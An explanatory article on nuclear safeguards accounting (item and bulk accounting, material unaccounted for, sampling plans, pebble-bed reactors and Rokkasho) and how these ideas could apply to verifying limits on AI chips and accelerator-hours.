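# Item Accounting and Bulk Accounting for AI Chips and Accelerator-Hours

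## Counting items and measuring bulk material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses records and inspections, known as nuclear safeguards, to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material into weapons. Safeguards are based on accounting, in which the operator of a reactor or fuel plant keeps an account of the material on site and inspectors check it against what they find. The account can be kept by item accounting, which counts and identifies discrete units whose contents stay unaltered, such as fuel assemblies, or by bulk accounting, which measures material that has no fixed units, such as plutonium in solution. Every figure in bulk accounting carries a measurement error.

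Researchers studying how governments could verify limits on artificial intelligence have looked to this practice because advanced AI also depends on a physical input that is hard to make, specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment and describes many nuclear safeguards as a kind of accounting.

A government can regulate AI through its hardware by limiting who holds which chips, or by attaching duties or limits to what anyone computes. The United States took the first approach with export controls on high-end AI chips for more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act takes the second. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra obligations, once its training has taken more than 10^25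 arithmetic operations, though the developer may contest the presumption (summarized in the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

Chips and accelerator-hours call for different accounts. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier trying to rule out undeclared computing must establish both that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips and that the known data centers can account for their use. The first test concerns objects and the second concerns activity, so a state could pass either one while failing the other. For example, every chip could be in its registered place while all of them were being used for a forbidden training run.

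### Item facilities and bulk handling facilities

The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the standard definitions. An item facility holds all its nuclear material in item form, and "the integrity of the item remains unaltered" for as long as the item is there. Most reactors are item facilities, as are stores for reactor fuel. A bulk handling facility holds, processes or uses material in bulk form. These facilities include enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium and uranium from spent fuel.

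Material is in item form when it consists of units that an inspector can identify one by one, such as a fuel assembly (the bundle of metal-clad rods that goes into a reactor as one piece), a single rod or a drum. Liquids, gases and powders are bulk material. So are fuel pellets if the operator does not identify each one in the accounts, even though they are solid and could be counted. The same material can change from one form to the other. Uranium powder in a sealed, numbered drum is an item, and it becomes bulk material when a worker tips it into a blender.

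An item can keep its integrity even if its composition changes. Fission changes the composition of fuel inside a reactor, but most reactors are item facilities because each fuel assembly stays in one piece. The operator uses the reactor's power output to calculate how much uranium has burned up and how much plutonium has formed, and records both as inventory changes without having to open the assembly.

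The IAEA notes that its Glossary has no legal status. European Union law, which does bind operators, has used much the same wording. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) defined an item as "an identifiable unit such as a fuel assembly or a fuel pin". *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) has since followed under the same title.

Inspectors verify items by counting them, reading their identification marks, taking some nondestructive measurements, and checking that nobody has opened or altered them. In bulk areas, they make their own measurements of the flows and stocks that the operator has declared.

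### Areas, batches and the amount that matters

A material balance area is a bounded area in which the operator must be able to determine the quantity in each transfer in or out and, whenever necessary, the quantity inside. The area's size is a matter of judgment, and one IAEA criterion relates it to how accurately the balance can be closed. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step. A large plant can contain several areas of different kinds, such as one for powder processing and another for finished assemblies.

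The unit of record within an area is the batch, a portion of material whose composition and quantity are defined by a single set of specifications or measurements. A batch may be one item, several items or a quantity of bulk material.

The account also needs a scale for judging discrepancies. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures differ from critical masses because they allow for losses in manufacture. Under the IAEA's inspection criteria, the quantity goal at a facility is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more between two successive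 stock-takings.

### The balance equation

At a stock-taking the operator compares the records with what is physically there. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

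A hypothetical storage pond starts the year with 120 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and ships 16, so its book inventory is 144. If inspectors find 144 assemblies with the right identities, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If they find only 143 of them, one assembly is missing, and the inventory list will show which one.

Real accounts are kept in grams of uranium and plutonium, and nobody knows exactly how many grams an assembly contains. MUF still comes out at exactly zero because the operator uses the factory's figure, recorded on the assembly's label, instead of measuring the contents again. If the label reads 460 kg of uranium but the assembly contains 458 kg, the operator records 460 kg both on arrival and in the year-end inventory, so the error cancels. This works only while the assembly stays intact, because the label is no longer reliable once somebody has opened the assembly.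 The IAEA's rule is therefore that MUF in an item area should be zero, and that any other value indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that needs investigation.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium in its tanks, receives 500 kg and ships 490 kg. Its book inventory is then 50 kg. If the operator measures 48.8 kg in the tanks, MUF is 1.2 kg. This may not be a real loss, because each of the four quantities comes from weighing, volume readings and chemical samples, which all have errors, and some plutonium always remains in pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. The IAEA therefore expects a nonzero MUF in a bulk area. It tests whether the MUF is larger than measurement error alone would explain by comparing it with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that such error would produce.

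The IAEA's table of expected uncertainties, which dates from the 1970s, gives a relative standard deviation of 1% for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. As a rough guide, 1% of the 500 kg that entered the invented plant gives a sigma-MUF of 5 kg, so a discrepancy of 1.2 kg is unremarkable. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had lost no plutonium would show an apparent loss of 8 kg or more, one significant quantity, in about one balance in eighteen. A plant from which someone had taken 8 kg would show a loss of 1.2 kg or less in about one balance in eleven. This overlap grows with the size of the plant, which is the difficulty at Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant.

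Someone diverting material from a bulk area can record the remaining inventory truthfully and pass the loss off as measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Counting items involves no measurement error, so someone who removes an item must falsify the records or leave a substitute, such as a dummy fuel assembly. Inspectors therefore focus on identity and tampering in item areas and on the quality of the measuring instruments in bulk areas.

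### Accelerators, operations and hours

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI computation, which consists largely of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Nvidia's data center graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are accelerators. Here, "chip" also means an accelerator.

The usual measure of a computation's size is its number of operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication or an addition. How to count them is partly a matter of convention. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells AI developers to count all operations equally, regardless of how many digits the numbers have.

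An accelerator-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, whether or not it is in use. A hall with 1,000 accelerators in working order offers 24,000 accelerator-hours a day.

Converting accelerator-hours to operations requires a figure for utilization, the share of an accelerator's theoretical peak operations that it actually achieves. Utilization is well below 100% in practice, partly because accelerators spend time waiting for data from their memory or from other chips. One of the Commission's worked examples is an image-generating model whose training took 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumes 50% utilization, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. The same hours at 40% would give about 0.9 × 10^23. The difference matters legally because a model with such abilities counts as general-purpose under the Commission's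 criterion if its training used more than 10^23 operations, according to the page *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission allows developers an error of 30% in such estimates.

Utilization also has two meanings, because training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. It can include these repeated operations or only the unique ones. If a chip runs at 60% of its peak and a third of that work is repetition, its utilization is 60% by the full count and 40% by the unique count. The Commission excludes such recomputation from the total that developers report, so a verifier who monitors the hardware can measure more operations than the developer declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations in which the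 chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

### Counted or measured, stock or flow

Treating chips as items and computing as bulk material is roughly right, but it conflates two distinctions. The first is whether an account counts identified units or measures a quantity. The second is whether it covers a stock, which is the amount present at a given moment, or a flow, which is the amount that passes over a period.

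| | Stock | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Fuel assemblies in a pond; chips in a data hall | Assemblies that a factory ships in a year; chips that a data hall receives in a year |
| Measured | Plutonium solution in a tank | Plutonium that enters a plant in a year; operations that a data hall performs in a month |

Plutonium in a tank is a stock of bulk material, so an inspector who distrusts a reading can measure it again later. Computing is a flow, and an unused accelerator-hour cannot be stored. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a related point, calling the nuclear analogy inexact because chips are where the process happens and data is what gets processed. In nuclear terms, a chip is closer to an enrichment machine than to uranium.

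Accelerator-hours fit more than one row of the table. A verifier with an accurate list of a site's working chips can calculate the hours available by multiplying the number of chips by the time elapsed, with little measurement. But the list doesn't show what the chips did in those hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer consumes, and treated classifying the type of work as a separate problem.

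Computing cannot be stored, so PB and PE in the balance equation are both zero. That leaves X, the computing that the site could have done, and Y, the computing that declared work and verified idle time explain. X minus Y is unexplained compute, the counterpart of MUF. If a plant operator mismeasures a shipment of plutonium in March, the material still exists somewhere, and the stock-taking in December offers a second chance to notice the error. Computing done in March leaves no stock to measure in December, so the evidence has to come from records made in March or from rerunning part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

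The products of computing, however, can be stored. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume the training elsewhere, and *Governing Through the Cloud* discusses how a customer could stay under a reporting threshold by training one model in stages across several providers or accounts. In nuclear safeguards, the equivalent with plutonium is called protracted diversion, the removal of many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. One defense is cumulative MUF, the sum of the discrepancies over several balance periods. A verifier of computing would need something similar, since monthly remainders too small to matter individually could add up to a training run over a year.

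## Item accounting in practice: fuel assemblies, fuel factories and pebble-bed reactors

Inspectors at a reactor or fuel store have to find out whether any fuel assembly on the list is missing, has been replaced with a dummy, or has had some of its rods removed. They have different checks for each.

### Verifying a store of fuel

At a stock-taking, the operator gives the inspectors a list of every item on the site. For a reactor's storage pond, the list gives each spent fuel assembly and its identification number. The inspectors first update the book inventory from the plant's records and shipping documents, then compare the result with what the state has reported. They can also use a reactor's operating records, which show the location of each fuel element at any time.

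The inspectors then count the assemblies and read their numbers. Somebody could copy a number onto a dummy, so the inspectors also test whether the object is fuel. Irradiated fuel gives off fast electrons that make the surrounding water glow blue (Cerenkov radiation). According to the IAEA, an inspector can tell irradiated fuel from other objects by looking straight down on an assembly through a device that intensifies this glow.

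The glow test gives a yes-or-no result and does not measure plutonium. *Nuclear Safeguards Considerations for the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR)* (Durst, Beddingfield and colleagues, 2009) explains that once an assembly has passed, the IAEA accepts the operator's calculated plutonium figure. Four United States national laboratories, led by Idaho, produced the study.

Fresh fuel does not glow, so inspectors check it with other instruments that do not damage it. A gamma-ray detector can show how enriched the uranium is, because each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. Another device sends neutrons in and counts the neutrons that come out at almost the same time, which indicates how much fissionable material the fuel contains.

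An operator can hide a missing assembly from an item count by borrowing one from another site. The IAEA can counter this by inspecting both sites at the same time or within a short period.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors traditionally aim to detect a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Spent fuel therefore needs a visit every quarter, while an annual stock-taking is enough for the uranium. Between visits, seals and cameras maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which is confidence that nobody has moved or opened an item since inspectors last verified it.

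A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but it does not keep anyone out. Passive seals have no electronics. Each has its own number and markings, closes a loop of material such as metal wire, and can be used only once. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop, often a fiber-optic cable, and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors can read some active seals remotely. They must also examine the container and how the seal is attached, since somebody could reach the contents through a hole in the container without disturbing the seal.

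Seals also let inspectors keep an item account of items they cannot see. Some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, so the core stays closed during some annual stock-takings. When that happens, inspectors check the seal on the reactor and rely on the earlier loading list for the core's contents. They examine the fuel itself when the operator next opens the core.

Workers sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. The IAEA resolves such cases by verifying the material again. Where that would be difficult, it normally covers each possible route with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single fault or act of tampering could disable both.

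### Three sizes of defect

The IAEA defines a "defect" as a statistically significant difference between the amount declared and the amount inspectors find. It distinguishes three levels. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, some of it remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

A sealed can that should hold 400 g of plutonium has a gross defect if it is full of sand, a partial defect if it holds 200 g, and a bias defect if it holds 396 g. A simple radiation test may be enough to detect the sand. Detecting the missing half requires measuring the amount of plutonium. Inspectors would probably have to weigh the contents and send a sample to a laboratory to detect the missing 4 g.

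### How many items to check

Measuring every item takes time, so inspectors usually check a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

- n is the number of items to check, rounded up to a whole number.
- N is the number of items in the group, or stratum, whose members are similar enough to verify in the same way.
- β is the probability of missing the diversion that the inspectors are willing to accept, so 1 − β is the detection probability.
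- D is the smallest number of defective items that would yield the amount the inspectors are looking for. It equals M/x, rounded up, where M is that amount and x is the average amount in one item.

If inspectors pick n items out of N at random, they miss any particular defective item with probability 1 − n/N and all D defective items with probability about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula, which is approximate because inspectors don't check the same item twice.

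Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 400 g of plutonium in each. A diverter who wants one significant quantity, 8 kg, must empty 20 cans, so N is 1,000 and D is 20. For a detection probability of 95%, β is 0.05. The twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.8609, so n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.8609) = 139.1, which rounds up to 140 checks. Calculated exactly, the chance that 140 checks miss all 20 empty cans is about 4.7%.

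The required sample grows quickly as each item holds more nuclear material. Durst and colleagues estimate that two or three spent fuel assemblies from an ordinary light water reactor contain a significant quantity of plutonium. If each of 1,000 assemblies held 4 kg, a diverter would need only two to obtain that amount. The table compares the two stores at the IAEA's three common verification levels and at 95%.

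| Detection probability | Checks among 1,000 cans (D = 20) | Checks among 1,000 assemblies (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 12 | 106 |
| 50% (medium) | 35 | 293 |
| 90% (high) | 109 | 684 |
| 95% | 140 | 777 |

A diverter could also take a little from many items. In the store of assemblies, 8 kg is the whole content of two assemblies, a tenth of the content of 20, or a hundredth of the content of 200. For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need to check 777 assemblies if two were empty, 140 if 20 were short, and only 15 if 200 were. A crude test would be enough to find an empty assembly, but the 15 checks would have to be precise enough to detect a 1% shortage. The IAEA therefore often uses nested sampling plans, which combine many quick checks with a few precise ones.

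The formula also depends on every check giving the right answer. If an instrument recognized only 80% of the defective cans it measured, the 140 checks in the first store would detect the diversion about 91% of the time instead of 95%.

### From powder to numbered assemblies

A fuel factory turns uranium powder into pellets, loads the pellets into metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies. It can therefore have a bulk area for the powder and pellets and an item area for the finished assemblies.

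Theft is easier to detect once uranium is in assemblies, as a hypothetical factory shows. It processes 500 tonnes of uranium a year, of which 4%, or 20,000 kg, is uranium-235. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for closing a balance in uranium fuel fabrication is 0.3%, giving a sigma-MUF of roughly 60 kg. Even if the factory had lost nothing, about one balance in ten would show an apparent loss of at least 75 kg, one significant quantity. An assembly containing 460 kg of this uranium holds 18.4 kg of uranium-235, so a thief would have to take five assemblies to get 75 kg, and an inventory check would find five serial numbers missing.

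However, any errors the factory made carry over into the item account. If the factory put slightly less uranium in each rod than was recorded on the assembly's label, the reactor's books would still balance because they rely on the label. Inspectors therefore have reason to closely check the step where bulk material becomes an item. They can sample pellets at the stations where workers load the rods, and they can scan a rod along its length with a gamma-ray detector to check that pellets fill it.

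Some material never becomes an item. Factories produce scrap and waste, and the expected uncertainties for these are much larger, at 4% for a separate scrap store and 25% for a separate waste store. Powder is also left in pipes and filters, and an operator can reduce the amount by cleaning the equipment before a stock-taking.

Material also moves through a factory all year, so an annual inspection would miss shipments that arrived and left between visits. The IAEA's approach for fuel factories includes short-notice random inspections. The operator submits operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive on unpredictable dates to compare the declarations with what they find. Because the figures are already submitted, the operator can't adjust them to suit the visit. The aim is to cover all transfers of nuclear material within the country, including any borrowing between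 plants.

### Half a million unmarked balls

In the reactors described so far, the fuel is in large assemblies. A pebble-bed reactor uses graphite balls called pebbles, which are 6 cm across and contain tiny coated grains of uranium fuel. The pebbles move down through the core and drop out at the bottom while the reactor is running. Durst and colleagues studied the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, a South African design that nobody had built when they wrote, so their figures are design values.

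The core would hold about 452,000 pebbles, each with 9 g of uranium. About 500 fresh pebbles would enter every day and 500 spent ones would leave for good. Another 2,900 a day, or one every 30 seconds, would go from the bottom back to the top. An average pebble would make six passes through the core before going to one of ten storage bins, each with room for 620,000 pebbles.

Pebbles have no serial numbers or other marks, and each contains very little material that a bomb-maker could use. The plutonium in a spent pebble is estimated at 0.154 g or 0.12 g, so a significant quantity would take 52,000 or 66,700 pebbles. The reactor would take more than three months to discharge even the lower number. A thief would need 86,800 fresh pebbles, or 87 of the 1,000-pebble drums in which they arrive, for a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Someone who secretly loaded pebbles designed to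 breed plutonium might need only about 20,000 for a significant quantity.

The IAEA's existing criteria for reactors would require inspectors to identify individual fuel items and verify some of them at random. Durst and colleagues consider this impractical for pebbles and propose a new category, the "bulk-fuel reactor". Among other comparisons, they note that a pebble holds about as much uranium as a pellet in a light water reactor's fuel rods, and that accountants at an ordinary fuel factory do not follow pellets one by one.

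They also point out that inspectors would have less access to a pebble-bed reactor. The operator of a light water reactor opens the core to refuel it, and inspectors can then look in and count the fuel assemblies. A pebble-bed reactor refuels while it is running, so inspectors might never see into the core during its 40-year life. Radiation would also keep them out of the spent fuel bins. The IAEA has long safeguarded Canadian-type reactors, which also refuel while running and present the same problem with the core, but their spent fuel consists of items that inspectors can count and identify.

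### The case for counting pebbles

Other specialists thought item accounting could work. Durst and colleagues describe two such proposals, both of which rely mainly on counting pebbles as they move. Bueker proposed one for the German Thorium High Temperature Reactor (THTR), which held about 670,000 pebbles and ran from 1984 to 1990. He used a barrel of 1,000 pebbles as the unit of account, which makes counting easier but introduces error because it relies on assumptions about how tightly the pebbles pack.

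The other was by J. Slabber, of the company developing the South African reactor. He placed counters on the line that feeds fresh fuel into the core and on the lines that take pebbles out of it and carry them back to the top, to the storage bins or, as samples, to a laboratory. Cameras and seals would cover the same routes. If the counters were perfect, the number of pebbles inside would equal the number that had entered minus the number that had left. The plant would already have to handle pebbles one at a time, because a device under the core separates them and an instrument then measures each one to determine whether it should go through the core again.

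A count of half a million unmarked pebbles can tolerate a large error, because even a large miscount would represent only a small quantity of plutonium. At 500 pebbles a day, about 7.3 million would leave the reactor in 40 years. The entry and exit counts would have to drift apart by 0.7%, always in the same direction, for the gap to reach 52,000 pebbles. But if the balance also depended on the counters for the 2,900 pebbles that return to the top each day, it would include about 42 million more readings, and a steady error of a little over 0.1% would produce the same gap.

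The only operating evidence comes from the HTR-10, a small Chinese test reactor with about 28,000 pebbles in its core. Its operators said they were not certain how many pebbles were inside because duplicate counters did not exactly agree. Durst and colleagues call the difference minor but conclude that continuity of knowledge "is already lost", since the operator could not declare a fixed number for inspectors to verify. This shows that pebble counters don't produce the zero discrepancy that an item account requires, but not that the errors would matter, because at the plutonium and uranium contents given in the study, the HTR-10's whole core would hold less than a third of a significant quantity of either material.

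A stronger objection is that the counters can fail. The counters could maintain the number balance without Slabber's cameras, but if the counters failed, inspectors could not tell from the pictures whether the pebbles that passed had been fresh fuel, spent fuel, plain graphite or secret targets. A power failure could also disable both. Durst and colleagues note that the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge before, at Monju, a Japanese fast breeder reactor. In a pond, inspectors would recover by recounting the assemblies, but nobody had a proven way to recount a pebble-bed core.

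### Two balances for one reactor

The laboratories propose keeping both item and bulk accounts. Inspectors would count pebbles and include the counting error in MUF. They would treat each drum of fresh fuel as an item, check its number, and test a random selection of drums by weighing them and measuring the uranium-235 inside. They would measure how high the pebbles reach in the storage bins by lowering a radiation detector down a built-in tube. They would estimate the plutonium in the core from the reactor's power output and computer models of fuel burnup.

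*Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards* (Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper by four of the same people, proposes combining the counting error and the bulk error in quadrature, which means taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It claims that the total is smaller than either error alone, which cannot be right. If the count were uncertain by 1,000 pebbles and the bulk estimate by 5,000, the total would be about 5,100, more than either error.

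In this example, a weighted average of the two independent estimates reduces the error only to about 980, hardly better than the count alone. Boyer and colleagues expect that, with existing instruments, the bulk estimate would be less accurate than the count. It is therefore mainly useful as a check on the counters and a fallback if they fail.

Over the years the combined MUF might approach a significant quantity, and the two papers differ on what should happen then. Boyer and colleagues suggest that the operator may have to shut the reactor down and empty the core into the storage bins. The earlier team thought it unlikely that the IAEA would ever ask for this or that the operator would agree, given the cost. If the core were not emptied, inspectors would have to estimate its contents from power records, counters and samples, and the bulk account would have no real stock-taking for the largest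 stock in use.

### Broken pebbles and burnup

Some pebbles crack or wear down. The device under the core would pick out broken, damaged and undersized pebbles and send them to a separate store. Counting alone is difficult there because two fragments may come from one pebble or from two. The store is also a possible diversion route. Durst and colleagues point out that a diverter could make target pebbles slightly undersized so that they would be easy to pick out later. The plant's own machinery would remove such pebbles from the flow.

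The laboratories propose checking the store of broken pebbles in the same way as the spent fuel bins. Inspectors would measure how full it is and how radioactive the contents are, and compare the results with the reading of the counter on the line leading there. They would examine the store of plain graphite balls in the same way, in case somebody had hidden spent fuel in it. Both stores would need instrument tubes, which designers would have to plan before construction.

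Burnup, the extent to which a pebble's fuel has been used up, is harder to verify. Every pebble takes its own path through the core, and pebbles near the center are exposed to a different flow of neutrons from those near the edge. Two pebbles with the same burnup can therefore give quite different radiation readings, especially in the first six months after they leave the reactor, so simple measurements of total neutrons and gamma rays may not distinguish ordinary fuel from a target pebble of depleted uranium. Some of the difference fades with time. Durst and colleagues think simple readings might be reliable for pebbles that have cooled for five years, but that would be far too late for a three-month detection goal.

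Boyer and colleagues suggest putting high-resolution gamma-ray detectors on the fuel lines to record each pebble's detailed spectrum. The pebbles are unmarked, but inspectors could use the spectrum like a serial number to check whether the pebble that left one point was the one that arrived at the next. The operator could use the same readings to run the core efficiently, which might make the cost easier to accept. Neither paper reports a test of the idea, and the detector would have to measure a pebble every 30 seconds.

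### What decides the classification

Most of the differences among these cases arise from whether each unit can be individually identified, whether it stays intact, how many units make up an amount that matters, and whether inspectors can reach them.

| | Identity | Integrity | Units per significant quantity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent assemblies in a pond | Number on each | Intact | 2 or 3 | Visible from above |
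| Assemblies in a closed core | Number on each | Intact | 2 or 3 | At refueling, with a seal in between |
| Pellets in a factory | None | Intact until scrapped | About 200,000, at 4% uranium-235 | Open to sampling |
| Fresh pebbles in sealed drums | Number on each drum | Seal shows any opening | 87 drums | Open to counting and weighing |
| Pebbles in a running core | None | Some break | About 104,000 | None |

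Item accounting can track a container instead of each object inside it. Fresh pebbles have no numbers, but a sealed drum of 1,000 pebbles does, so item accounting works at the level of the drum until a worker empties it into the reactor. The designer of an account can therefore choose which unit to track, provided that the unit stays closed for as long as it is counted as one item.

A counting error matters less when the material is divided among many small items. Losing track of one spent assembly could mean losing a third or a half of a significant quantity, so inspectors must explain every discrepancy. Losing track of 100 spent pebbles would mean losing about 0.2% of a significant quantity. Requiring an exact count of pebbles would cause constant false alarms over trivial amounts, which is a good reason to allow a MUF even though each pebble is a solid object that a machine can count.

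Access to the fuel matters most after something has gone wrong. Inspectors cannot see the fuel in a closed light water reactor core for a year or more, just as they cannot see the pebbles in a pebble bed. The IAEA still treats light water reactor fuel as items because inspectors can rely on the seal and, if it fails, look at the fuel when the operator next opens the core. A running pebble-bed core may never give them that chance. The choice between item and bulk accounting therefore depends partly on the plant's design, and a tube in a storage bin or a better detector on a fuel line could change which is practical.

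## Bulk accounting in practice: Rokkasho and near-real-time accountancy

A fuel factory turns bulk material into numbered items, and a reprocessing plant does the reverse. The item account for an assembly ends when a machine cuts it up. Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is the largest plant where the IAEA has had to account for material through this change. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited designed it to process 800 tonnes of heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel) a year. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes it as far beyond anything the IAEA had faced before. Rokkasho shows what happens to a measured account when the quantities become very large, a problem also faced by a verifier who tries to measure the computing at a big data center.

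### From assemblies to powder

If each assembly contained 460 kg of uranium, Rokkasho would take in about 1,700 assemblies a year. They arrive in casks, and workers unload them under water. Radiation detectors in the unloading canals record the neutrons and gamma rays from each assembly, twelve cameras watch the storage ponds from above, and six underwater cameras check that the casks leave empty. More cameras and detectors follow each assembly to the shearing machine, where the operator's cameras can read its number. Up to this point, inspectors can account for the plutonium by counting assemblies.

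The machine then chops the assembly into short pieces, and acid dissolves the fuel out of them. Plutonium from different assemblies mixes in the same tanks, so there are no longer separate items to count, and a thief could draw off any amount.

The first accurate measurement of the plutonium comes in the input accountability tank, which collects the dissolved fuel. Before that, the only figure for an assembly is the reactor operator's calculation. Inspectors call the gap between the calculated and measured amounts the shipper/receiver difference. Ehinger and Johnson attribute it partly to poor reactor calculations and partly to poor control of material in the first stages of reprocessing. For example, inspectors at a small German plant in Karlsruhe learned that the operator was filtering samples before analyzing them. The analysis therefore missed any plutonium in undissolved particles, which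 passed into the next material balance area, ended up in the waste and added to the MUF there.

To measure the plutonium in a tank, the operator needs the volume of the liquid and its plutonium concentration. Instruments bubble air through thin tubes in the liquid, and the pressure required depends on the liquid's depth and density. To convert pressure to volume, the operator first calibrates the tank by adding known amounts of liquid and recording the readings. A laboratory then measures the concentration in a sample. Small design faults can make these measurements wrong. The Japanese built an exact copy of the input tank to study before they installed the real one, but tests in the plant still showed that protective sheaths around the tubes were trapping air and producing false readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

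The solution goes from the input tank through pulsed columns, tall vessels in which a solvent separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. An evaporator then concentrates the plutonium solution, and the operator measures it accurately again in a product tank. An on-site conversion plant turns it into a mixed powder of plutonium and uranium oxides, where measurements are less accurate. Instruments in Rokkasho's conversion area track plutonium with an uncertainty of around 6%, according to Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015), in *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*. Once the powder is in closed, numbered containers, inspectors can go back to item accounting.

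Some plutonium leaves in waste, including the empty metal cladding, crates of contaminated equipment and canisters of glass. Detectors count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and inspectors work out the plutonium from the plutonium-to-curium ratio in the input solution. Ehinger and Johnson call the results "semi-quantitative". The method assumes that undissolved fuel has the same ratio, which specialists were still debating when Ehinger and Johnson wrote.

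### How large a loss the account can reveal

Suppose inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. If measurement errors are normally distributed, the inspectors should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 times sigma-MUF, because measurement error alone produces a larger MUF 5% of the time.

Now suppose somebody removes an amount L. The MUF will scatter around L instead of zero. For a 95% chance of an alarm, L has to lie another 1.645 sigma above the alarm level, so that only 5% of outcomes fall short of it:

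L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

A loss therefore has to be about 3.3 times the measurement error before inspectors can expect to detect it at these odds. The next table applies this rule to the IAEA's expected errors for different kinds of plant. The last column shows the yearly throughput at which 3.29 sigma equals one significant quantity. If a plant handles more than that and closes its balance once a year, accounting alone cannot meet the standard.

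| Type of plant | Expected error | Largest yearly throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment (low-enriched) | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium from reprocessing | 0.8% | 2,800 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium from reprocessing | 1.0% | 240 kg of plutonium |

Spent fuel from ordinary reactors is roughly 1% plutonium, so Rokkasho's 800 tonnes of heavy metal would contain about 8 tonnes. A 1% measurement error gives a sigma-MUF of 80 kg and a detection threshold of about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If someone took one significant quantity (8 kg) over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

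By the same arithmetic, the problem grew as the IAEA moved from small plants to large ones. Ehinger and Johnson give throughputs for the Karlsruhe plant, which ran from 1971 to 1990, and for Tokai, Japan's earlier reprocessing plant.

| Plant | Heavy metal a year | Plutonium a year | Sigma-MUF at 1% | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 t | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Tokai | 100 t | about 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg |
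| Rokkasho (design) | 800 t | about 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |

At Karlsruhe, yearly accounting could almost detect the loss of one significant quantity. To detect such a loss, Rokkasho would need a sigma-MUF of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its yearly plutonium throughput.

The 1% figure is old, and some instruments are much more accurate. Cipiti and colleagues put the error at 0.05% for good scales and between 0.05% and 1% for the pressure instruments. But the balance also includes sampling errors, laboratory errors, waste and material stuck in equipment. Even if JNFL could reduce the total error to 0.3%, the threshold at Rokkasho would still be about 79 kg.

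### Closing the balance every month

The error in a yearly balance is large partly because a year's throughput is large. Near-real-time accountancy breaks the year into short periods, each with its own balance, so inspectors compare the error from a smaller flow with the same 8 kg. They also get a result sooner, whereas a yearly check could come many months after a theft. The delay matters because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is much closer to a usable form than plutonium in spent fuel.

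Once a year, the Rokkasho operator is supposed to flush out the plant and drain the material into tanks for a full stock-taking. A monthly balance is taken while solution is still moving, so the operator first declares a cutoff time for every figure in the balance. A good cutoff falls when most of the plutonium is in calibrated tanks and little is in places that nobody can measure directly. The operator then reports volumes and concentrations for the tanks, and the inspectors check some of these figures with their own samples.

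At the monthly cutoff, inspectors could not take enough random samples to verify the whole inventory, because Rokkasho's sampling system sends vials through tubes on a preset program and can draw from only a few vessels at once. The IAEA therefore verifies material in the process about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

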